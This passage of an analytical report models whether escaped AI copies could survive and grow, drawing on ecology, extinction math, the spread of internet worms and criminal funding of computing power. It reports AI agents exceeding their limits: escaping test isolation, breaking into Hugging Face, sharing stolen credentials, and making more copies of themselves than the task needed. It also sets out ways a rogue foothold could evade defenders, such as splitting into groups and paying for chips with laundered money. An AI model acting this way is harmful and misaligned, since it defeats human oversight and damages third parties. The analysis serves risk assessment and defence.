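where *A* is the quality of the software, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ says how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. As Ord explains, this raises the exponent on *A* to 1 + λ − β, which plays the role of θ.

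Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes θ about 1.4, so software would improve faster and faster even with a fixed stock of chips. This result is very uncertain, because returns increase only if λ/β is above 1, and the 90% intervals for two of the three fields extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips.

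AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Even on a generous reading of Anthropic engineers' own reports, the recent figure is about 9%. The software feedback loop still seems too weak to sustain acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

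When two developers compete, the one with more computing power has a direct advantage because it can run more AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that λ falls below 1 when parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. Duplication reduces the majority's research advantage but doesn't reverse it. Even if λ were only 0.5, a majority with 99 times the computing power would improve its software about ten times as fast as a foothold that started with the same software.

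The foothold's lack of chips might hurt it most in testing ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them. If that number scales in proportion to OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, a 500-chip foothold could run several hundred to tens of thousands, but it would have very little computing power for their experiments.

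Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for scarce chips. Their main model suggests that it can, but they found that it can't when they allowed for experiments getting larger as frontier models grow. If the second model is right, the foothold's researchers would achieve little on their own, and the foothold would depend on copying other people's results.

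There is less evidence on hacking, and it concerns how much agents gain from spending more on a single task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI security agents at different budgets. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents generally succeeded more often with larger budgets, though the benefit varied widely. On BOTS v1, a defensive exercise in which agents investigate attacks, larger budgets didn't meaningfully improve results, often because the agent had already missed an important clue. Defenders with far more computing power may therefore gain little by spending more on each investigation, although they can run many more investigations at once.

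The study didn't measure how fast an attacker's resources grow, so we can't estimate θ from it. But no attacker can succeed more than 100% of the time, so extra spending on the same target must eventually bring smaller gains. Together with the supply of easy targets, this suggests that θ is below 1 for a foothold that gets its resources by hacking. For fully automated AI research, θ is probably above 1. A foothold would then gain on the majority most easily while it was small and growing through theft, and would struggle once it needed better models than it could copy.

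## Surviving while rare: invasion and critical population size

The doubling times used so far are averages, and a foothold of a few copies may die out before it is large enough for averages to describe it well. Biologists face the same problem with mutants and introduced species. Much of their theory rests on the invasion criterion, under which a type spreads if its growth rate is positive while it is rare and the resident type is abundant.

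In most ecological models the resident population holds steady, so a rare species that grows at all also gains share. But the aligned majority is also growing, so a rogue foothold can grow without gaining share.

### Invading a population of opponents

Evolutionary game theory uses payoffs in place of growth rates. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why fights within a species seldom end in death. They defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population uses it. Let *E_J*(*I*) be the expected payoff to strategy *I* against an opponent using *J*. Then *I* is stable if, for every other strategy *J*, either

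*E_I*(*I*) > *E_I*(*J*), or

*E_I*(*I*) = *E_I*(*J*) and *E_J*(*I*) > *E_J*(*J*).

A rare mutant meets almost only residents, so the first line compares how well each type does against residents. The second line covers ties, because a mutant that does equally well can become more common by luck until mutants often meet each other. Residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

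Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies. A Hawk, which always attacks dangerously, averaged 80 points against a Mouse, which flees from danger. Two Mice averaged 29 each, so a rare Hawk would spread quickly among Mice. The Hawk averaged −18 against a Retaliator, which fights harmlessly until attacked and then hits back. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, so a rare Hawk could not invade them.

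But mice also earn 29 among retaliators, so they can spread by chance. Once mice exceed 7% of the population, a threshold that depends on the simulation's payoffs, a strategy that occasionally attacks to test its opponent does better than the Retaliator. A rogue AI would have a similar opening if most members of the majority fought back but enough of them never did.

Some strategies that fail alone can succeed in groups. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton showed this for cooperation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), using a repeated game. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

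Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Players who always defect average 10 points per match against each other, and a lone tit-for-tat player averages 9 against them, so it cannot invade. Two tit-for-tat players average 30 each against each other. If a fraction *p* of a tit-for-tat player's matches are with other tit-for-tat players, it averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 once *p* is above 1/21. A small cluster can therefore invade if its members meet each other in about 5% of their matches. Rogue copies that share stolen passwords or money might benefit in the same way from arriving together.

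### Coexistence, and where the criterion fails

A successful invader can coexist with the resident instead of replacing it. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, by the ecologist Chesson, measures stable coexistence by how quickly species recover from low density. Under the related mutual invasibility criterion, two species coexist if each can increase when it is rare and the other is common. A rogue foothold that depends on careless server owners might coexist with the aligned majority in this way. It would stop growing once such owners ran short, but it could persist at a small size.

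Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* that the criterion can mislead in both directions. An invader may do well at first and then disappear because its arrival pushes the residents into a new state that excludes it, an outcome known as "the resident strikes back". A foothold that grew until it provoked a crackdown would follow a similar course. Conversely, some species persist when common but cannot recover once they are rare.

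The invasion growth rate is also hard to define if the environment keeps changing in one direction as fast as the invader grows. AI models and defences change within months, so a rate measured this year may not apply next year. And the standard calculation treats populations as infinite, so it ignores the chance that a handful of individuals all die through bad luck.

### Chance extinction

The simplest model of bad luck is a branching process, in which every individual reproduces at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*, independently of the others. Let *x* be the probability that the line descended from one founder eventually dies out. The first event is a death with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*). Otherwise it is a birth, and then two lines must both die out:

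*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *b*/(*b* + *d*) · *x*².

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*. If births don't exceed deaths, extinction is certain, as *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) shows. If they do, the smaller solution applies. With *n* founders, all *n* lines must fail, which gives the formula in *Single-cell mutational burden distributions in birth-death processes* (2023):

probability of extinction = (*d*/*b*)^*n*.

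If the birth rate *b* is 1.2 times the death rate *d*, a single founder's line dies out 83% of the time, even though the average population grows exponentially. With ten founders, every line dies out 16% of the time, and with twenty, about 3%.

For a rogue foothold, *b*/*d* is the reproduction number. The foothold that would double every three months if nobody interfered has a reproduction number of 1.5 when defenders remove just enough of it to hold its share steady. A foothold that starts as a single unit would then die out two times in three.

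The formula works only if the founders are independent. If a foothold runs 500 chips through three rented accounts, and defenders close whole accounts at a time, *n* is 3, not 500. At a reproduction number of 1.5, the foothold would die out 30% of the time.

### Founder numbers in the field

Introduced species provide a test of the branching formula, because people have released plants and animals in new places thousands of times. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined the results of 11 experiments. Ten times as many founders raised the odds of establishment 11-fold, with a 95% interval of 7 to 18.5. This agrees well with the formula, which predicts an increase of at least tenfold.

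Success in these experiments depended most on whether the number of founders was closer to 10 or to 100. At *b* = 1.2*d*, a population with ten founders would already survive 84% of the time, so adding more could help only a little. Many of the real populations therefore had a smaller margin of births over deaths, or their members needed one another.

Historical records are messier. Moulton and Cropper (2019) argued in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* that data from 832 bird introductions didn't support founder number as the main cause of success. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) found statistical errors in that analysis and a clear effect of founder number in the same data, which they reported in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. After they allowed for species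 and location, releasing ten times as many birds raised the odds of success about 2.6-fold.

That effect is much weaker than in the experiments, probably in part because people released many birds in unsuitable places. Where deaths exceed births, extinction is certain however many founders arrive. A rogue AI that can't pay for its computing power would have the same problem, and starting with more copies would only delay its extinction.

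In the group with the fewest founders, 64 of 227 introductions (28%) succeeded. Some of these successes may have involved more birds than were recorded. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, checked 23 reports of birds establishing themselves from fewer than 30 founders and could substantiate only two. In many of the other cases, people had released more birds there or nearby, or nobody had recorded the number released.

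The "tens rule", a popular rule of thumb, puts the general success rate much lower, with about a tenth of imported species establishing themselves and about a tenth of those becoming pests. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* recounts how the rule arose from British data, with an exception for organisms released to control weeds. These established themselves 61% of the time, partly because people released them in large numbers.

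Birds don't fit the tens rule either. In a global data set cited by *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, 744 of 1,466 bird introductions failed, so nearly half succeeded. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* reports that 59% of the species brought to Taiwan that had already invaded at least two countries became established there, compared with 23% of the rest. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* still lists the tens rule as a hypothesis, but the rule isn't a constant that we can apply to AI. The variation between species suggests that a model that had already survived one escape would be a greater risk than an untested one.

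A very small population can still grow and spread. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and within three decades their descendants had spread across Europe.

### When members need one another

The branching process assumes that individuals neither help nor hinder each other. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver, which is toxic to them, survived longer in groups than alone. Biologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations. Under a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it is below some critical size and grows if it is above it.

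*Stochastic foundations in nonlinear density-regulation growth* (2017) adds the effect of chance. If reproduction requires two individuals to meet, births rise roughly with the square of the population, while deaths rise in proportion to it. The table applies the paper's equations to a population with a critical size of about 20 and compares the results with those for independent founders at *b* = 1.2*d*.

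| Founders | Extinction if founders are independent | Extinction if births require pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 3% | 62% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 3% |

Ten independent founders are fairly safe, but ten that need partners are almost certainly doomed. Thirty will probably survive in either case.

### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to misaligned agents that hack into computers in order to run more agents. They count a unit as an active AI system that can help to add others, so a stolen machine or a copy of a model's weights doesn't count until it is running and taking part. The model has these quantities:

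- *N* is the number of units.
- *τ* (tau) is the average length of an attempt to add units.
- *μ* (mu) is the fraction of units lost during that time, for example through shutdowns or expired passwords.
- *κ* (kappa) is the number of units added per existing unit when an attempt succeeds.
- *q* is the probability that a unit working alone succeeds.

If every unit works alone, the population changes according to

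*τ* · *dN/dt* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*).

The rogue population grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*, which is the same as a reproduction number above one. Its size doesn't affect this condition, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to size.

If the units collaborate, all *N* of them work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). The equation becomes

*τ* · *dN/dt* = *N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*).

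To find *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching more deeply solves a steady proportion of the cases that remain, but each extra level multiplies the work required. More units can do more of this work, which leads to

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*_ref)(*N*/*N*_ref)^(−*β*).

Here *p*_ref is the success rate of a tested group with *N*_ref members, and *β* (beta) is the collaboration gain. Every doubling of the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−*β*). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the critical population:

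*N*_crit = *N*_ref · [(1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*).

In their worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, *μ*/*κ* is 20% and *β* is 0.035. If *κ* is 1 and *μ* is 0.2, a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt, and the group shrinks by 10% per attempt on average. To break even, a group must cut its failure rate from 90% to 80%, a ratio of 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power 1/0.035 gives about 29, so the critical population is about 29 times as large as the original group, or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that couldn't sustain itself, even though a population of 1,000 of the same agents could grow by about 2% per attempt.

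Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the threshold is.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| none | 463 |
| *β* doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| defenders remove 30% per attempt, not 20% | about 21,000 |

In this model, if faster removal raises losses by half, the critical population becomes 45 times larger, because each doubling of the group improves its chances so little. A modest improvement in the agents reduces the critical population about as sharply, and at a 20% success rate the group of 16 no longer shrinks.

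The value of *β* is unknown. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. In the example, these values give thresholds from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit also uses only three data points, and exploiting a flaw is only one step in adding a unit. Tests of AI self-copying indicate roughly how often single agents succeed, but the model requires success rates for groups of many sizes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the largest group in its published tests of this kind.

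### What the threshold depends on

Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy and state its assumptions. One is that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to *N*, as if it let every member of the group bring in others. A stolen password for a single cloud account wouldn't do that. If each success instead made room for 50 more units regardless of the group's size, a group of 16 agents would grow to about 30 and level off without taking off.

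The equation also tracks the average population, even though a shared attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. In the example, success multiplies the group by 1.8 and failure multiplies it by 0.8. With a 20% success rate, the average stays constant, but a group with the expected two successes in ten attempts shrinks to 54% of its original size. For a typical group to grow, the success rate has to exceed 27.5%, which raises the threshold from 463 to about 7,800. The two thresholds would be much closer if each attempt added or lost only a few per cent of the units.

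Another assumption is that computers and passwords never become scarce. As they ran out, *κ* would fall and growth would stop, as in the logistic model.

The model also assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of units whatever the population's size. Larger groups may be easier to notice, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting *μ* rise with *N*. Suppose the fraction lost in the example starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point for every thousand units. The population then grows only when it has between about 570 and 7,400 units. A group that passes the lower threshold settles near the upper one, so detection limits the foothold's size without eliminating it. If losses instead rise by three points per thousand units, no group can grow.

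In a related version of the model, agents get in each other's way as their numbers increase, and growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 units. Crawley and Tanaka note that agents could avoid this by leaving some units idle or splitting into independent groups. Rogue copies might hide from defenders in the same way, though they would lose some of the benefits of collaboration.

Splitting into separate groups also limits how much of a foothold a single discovery can destroy. *Mass extinctions* models animals living in flocks, where all the members of a flock die at once. When flocks start new ones at a fixed rate, the whole population dies out if the flocks are too large. A foothold that needs a large group to grow may therefore be easier to destroy in one operation than scattered, self-sufficient copies.

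### One success among many attempts

If each foothold survives with probability *f*, at least one of *m* independent footholds survives with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. At *b* = 1.2*d*, a single copy survives 17% of the time, so at least one of 13 independent escapes survives more than 90% of the time. Even if only one escape in a hundred survived, 300 escapes would produce at least one survivor with 95% probability.

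Attempts by copies of the same model wouldn't be fully independent. Defenders who catch one copy can close the gap it used, which makes later attempts harder. But an unnoticed weakness could let many copies through at once.

A critical population makes repeated small escapes much less dangerous, provided that the escaped copies can't find each other. In the model where births require pairs, there is only a 19% chance that at least one of a hundred separate footholds of ten units each survives, while a single foothold of thirty survives 97% of the time. If the hundred groups merged, the resulting population of 1,000 would almost certainly grow. Defenders facing this kind of foothold therefore gain a lot by cutting the links between groups, even before they can remove every group.

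The footholds that survive tend to be those that were lucky early. At *b* = 1.2*d*, the surviving lines eventually average six times the size given by the exponential growth formula, because the formula gives the average over all lines, including the five in six that die out. Investigators who discover a foothold only after it has survived this stage, and estimate its growth rate from its first few months, will probably overestimate how fast it will grow afterward.

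## Self-copying software, from internet worms to AI agents

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Worms are the fastest recorded example of digital compounding. Researchers logged the spread of several worms minute by minute, so we know how quickly a few copies became many thousands and why the growth stopped.

### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm began to spread rapidly through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 machines infected in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. An almost identical version had appeared a week earlier but spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses, whereas the new version gave each copy its own random list.

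Slammer appeared in January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The whole program was 376 bytes and fitted into a single packet of data, so a copy could send itself to thousands of addresses a second without waiting for replies.

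A worm that searches at random grows logistically, because more and more of its attempts hit machines that already have it. At Slammer's initial pace, a logistic curve starting from one machine would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Slammer fell behind that curve after its copies filled the available bandwidth and began to interfere with each other.

Code Red slowed as it ran out of vulnerable machines and as owners repaired or disconnected infected ones. It then stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to. When it started again on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 machines in a day, roughly three quarters of the earlier total. The number was probably lower because some owners had installed Microsoft's patch in the meantime. That patch had come out 23 days before the July outbreak, and the patch for Slammer's flaw came out about six months before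 that worm struck.

### How fast defenders had to act

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm modelled on Code Red. It could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. With 2³² possible addresses, an infected machine would at first find a new victim every

2³²/(10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds,

or about 20 minutes. One defence in the simulation blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected. It held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if it cut off each machine within 20 minutes of infection. At that point a machine infects one other, on average, before it loses contact, so the reproduction number is one.

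The other defence recognised the worm's content and blocked it wherever it came from. A single signature stopped every copy, so defenders had about two hours from the first infection to react. Against a worm that searched ten times as fast, defenders had to react within 3 minutes using the first defence, or 18 minutes using the second, to hold infections to 10%.

Gaps in coverage mattered as much as reaction time. When content filters covered three quarters of customer networks and reacted within two hours, the worm reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because those providers carry most traffic. But when the worm searched for targets ten times as fast, even filters at the top 100 providers couldn't keep it below 18%, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread through the few paths between vulnerable machines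 that the filters didn't cover.

The Slammer worm spread too fast for filters to contain it, although many sites began filtering within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes it as an ideal case for filtering, because it was easy to recognise and used a network port that little other traffic needed. The filters reduced congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

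Content filtering also depends on every copy looking alike. If a worm changes its code each time it spreads, defenders may need a new signature for every infected machine, in which case content filtering works no better than the first defence. An AI agent that writes a different attack for each target would cause the same problem.

### Conficker's long survival

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, shows how long an infection can last after defenders take control of it. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 to 15 million infected machines in total.

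Infected machines looked for instructions at a new set of internet addresses every day. A group of companies and researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, then registered or blocked them before its authors could use them. The authors later raised the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day. The defenders made small mistakes twice in March 2009, and both times the authors regained contact with some of the machines and updated them. The defenders otherwise mostly kept control, and the authors eventually gave up.

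Even so, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast the infection declined. Cleaning up seemed to take even longer than replacing old computers that ran Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller wasn't worth removing.

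The machines Conficker infected were harmless mainly because they needed instructions from outside. Cutting off a rogue AI's communications would achieve less if each copy could plan for itself. Defenders would then have to find the machines one by one, which the campaign against Conficker failed to do.

### Language models that copy themselves

A language model is much larger than a worm. The largest Qwen model in the experiments below takes up about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as much as Slammer, and needs expensive chips to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could nevertheless spread as worms do. They built servers with deliberate security flaws. An agent had to break into one, copy a language model onto it along with the software that lets the model act as an agent,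 and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server. Copies of it then succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. These copies gained full control of the later servers more than 90% of the time, but usually failed while handing over the copying task, moving the files or starting the new model. Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its runs.

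Among closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6%. None of these models had access to its own weights, so each copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The next generation therefore consists of Qwen agents with Qwen's success rate, however good Claude is at installing the first copy.

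These percentages exclude runs where the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its first 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 19% to 7%. But its refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals with further training.

The researchers also tried a chain across rented machines on three continents. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy attacked a machine in Finland, and the copy there attacked one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often a chain would succeed. If each step has a 33% chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would get through all three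 without a second try.

### From success rates to growth

Under Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition, a population of agents that work alone grows if *q*, the success rate per attempt, is greater than *μ*/*κ*. Each success in Palisade's tests added one copy, so *κ* is 1. If an attempt takes an hour, a little longer than a step in the chain, the population grows as long as defenders remove less than a fraction *q* of it per hour. The table shows what this would mean if agents outside the laboratory kept the same success rates and never ran out of targets.

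| Model and target | Success rate | Doubling time with no removals | Average survival time needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first server | 33% | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first server | 19% | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second server | 9% | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third server | 6% | 12 hours | 17 hours |

By this standard, defenders are rarely fast enough to stop growth. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies lasted ten days on average, defenders would remove only about 0.4% of them an hour, and a success rate of 0.5% would be enough for the number of copies to grow.

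If growth continued at the rate in the first row, one copy would become 50 million in a little over two days. The supply of suitable machines, which sets the limit *K* in the logistic model, would run out long before that. Nobody has measured how many machines a model like Qwen could both break into and run on, so we can't use the table to predict how large such a population would get.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

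A longer experiment produced much slower growth. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on one chip. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines with many different security flaws. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (61.8%) per run, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

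About 44% of the worm's attempts to break into a machine succeeded, and 88% of successful break-ins led to a working copy. Multiplying the two gives a *q* of about 39%, higher than any Qwen model achieved in Palisade's tests. Yet the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. If its growth had been exponential, it would have doubled about every 29 hours.

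The number of copies rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly as only the harder targets were left. Straight-line growth means extra copies weren't speeding up the spread. But a network of 33 machines allows only five doublings, too few to show what would happen in a larger one.

The worm's main advantage over its predecessors was versatility. Code Red and Slammer each relied on one flaw, so installing one patch in advance would have stopped either of them. The AI worm looked for whatever weakness a machine had, and its copies shared the passwords they found and retried targets that other copies had failed to break into. When the researchers supplied published descriptions of flaws discovered after the model's training, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit them. Defenders have days to react to an adaptive worm, whereas Slammer gave them no time, but they have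 to fix many more weaknesses to stop it.

The number of infected machines overstates how much computing power the worm gained. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model. The others gave the worm passwords and new routes through the network, but relied on machines with such chips to run the model. A foothold like this could control thousands of office computers and still have almost none of the world's AI computing power.

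Guan and colleagues did not have enough chips for every simulated network, so in the main runs all copies of the worm used a language model running on a shared pool of chips. They note that this may have made the worm seem to spread faster. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Why the laboratory rates are an upper bound

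Both studies gave the agents easier targets than most they would meet in the real world. Each of Palisade's servers had a simple flaw and stored login details for the whole machine where the agent could reach them, which is rare in practice. The servers had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence. In the worm study, every machine had at least one known weakness, all the machines could reach one another, and there was no antivirus software. The researchers also wrote tools to help the worm install itself, because the model often made mistakes when it tried to do so alone.

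Palisade's agents didn't have to search for a target either, because their instructions named it. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that only one attempt in a thousand is against such a server. A 33% success rate on those servers would then give an overall *q* of about 0.03%, and a population whose members last ten days would die out. The agents' real odds would be somewhat better, because they could reject most unsuitable machines in much less than an hour.

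The rates are an upper bound only for the models tested. Neither group trained its model for the task, and developers have since released more capable ones. Smaller models are also improving, so more machines can run a competent agent. Defenders can use the same technology to find and patch weaknesses, so *q* could rise or fall.

### Copying without being told to

In both experiments, people instructed the agents to spread. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied whether agents would copy themselves without being asked. They gave 21 models the job of running an online service on a cluster of computers, where an agent could add copies of itself with an ordinary management command. In one scenario the service was overloaded, and in the other an automatic process kept shutting copies down. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

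More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than they needed. Individual models' results varied sharply with the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies when the service was overloaded, but did so in nine of ten trials when copies were being shut down. Qwen-2.5-72B made too many in every overload trial and in none of the shutdown trials.

This is weak evidence that AI systems try to escape. The agents already controlled the cluster and had been told to keep the service available, which extra copies may help to do. The study does show that an agent can multiply as a side effect of an ordinary goal, without any desire to survive. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Air and colleagues cite, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as models' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and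 2025.

### Agents that entered real systems

In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company while pursuing an ordinary goal of this kind. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the test environment from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, might hold answers to their test problems. Using login details left exposed online, they entered its systems, ran code on 41 of the workers that process its data sets, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took in its systems over roughly two and a half days.

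The agents posted login details and working methods on an improvised message board, where agents in other test runs picked them up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or data sets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with AI tools, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

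Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents began leaving each other messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built another message board and found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour. Understanding what the alarm meant took more than three weeks, longer than any other step.

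According to Air and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview also escaped from an isolated test environment in an earlier incident at Anthropic. It found and exploited real vulnerabilities but didn't transfer its weights or copy itself.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to solve test problems during test runs that OpenAI could stop. A rogue foothold would have to keep running after its operator switched off the original. Still, the intrusion weakens the argument that agents succeed only against artificially easy targets, because Hugging Face had real defences.

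The argument about hardware is stronger. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. To spread to other machines, such a model would need a copy of its weights and hardware powerful enough to run them. The models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests needed only one or two chips, but they attacked much weaker targets. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so they may soon be able to break into well-defended systems. But the first ones able to do so may be too large to run on most of the machines they could reach.

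## Turning stolen money into more computing power

A model that is too large for the machines it can break into could still run on hardware it pays for. It would use its computing power to make money, pass the money through launderers, and spend what was left on more computing power. Human cybercriminals have run most of this loop for years, so their accounts give some idea of how fast a rogue foothold could grow by crime.

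### The growth rate of the loop

Let *y* be the money each chip brings in per month, *k* the fraction left after laundering fees and seizures, *f* the fraction of the remainder that goes on computing power, and *p* the price of a chip. The number of chips then grows each month by the fraction

*ykf*/*p* − *ℓ*,

where *ℓ* is the fraction of its chips that the foothold loses in a month. If the foothold buys its chips, *p* is the purchase price and *ℓ* covers seizures and breakdowns. If it rents them by the month, *p* is a month's rent and *ℓ* is 1, because every lease runs out and the foothold has to pay again. When a provider closes a rented account early, the chips stop earning, so the damage appears as a lower *y*.

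Suppose an H100 rents for a round $2.50 an hour, or about $1,800 a month and $22,000 a year. Suppose also that the foothold keeps half its income and spends 80% of that on chips and the rest on false identities, stolen passwords and paid helpers. Each dollar of income then buys 40 cents' worth of computing power.

| Income per chip per hour | Monthly change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | −20% | halves in about three months |
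| $6.25 | none | size constant, share falls |
| $6.75 | +8% | doubles in nine months, share constant |
| $7.90 | +26% | doubles in three months |
| $12.50 | +100% | doubles every month |

A foothold that earns only a quarter more than it needs to break even doubles every three months. But if seizures cut the fraction it keeps from 50% to 40%, or if rents rise by a quarter, doubling takes about five years.

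Nobody has measured *y* for a rogue AI. Legal work would avoid most of the laundering costs, so the foothold could break even on about $3.10 an hour. But anyone can rent chips for legal work, such as mining cryptocurrency, and competition tends to push the income from such work down towards the rent. To earn much more than the rent for long, the foothold would need better software than other customers have, or a source of income that law-abiding customers refuse.

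### What cybercriminals earn

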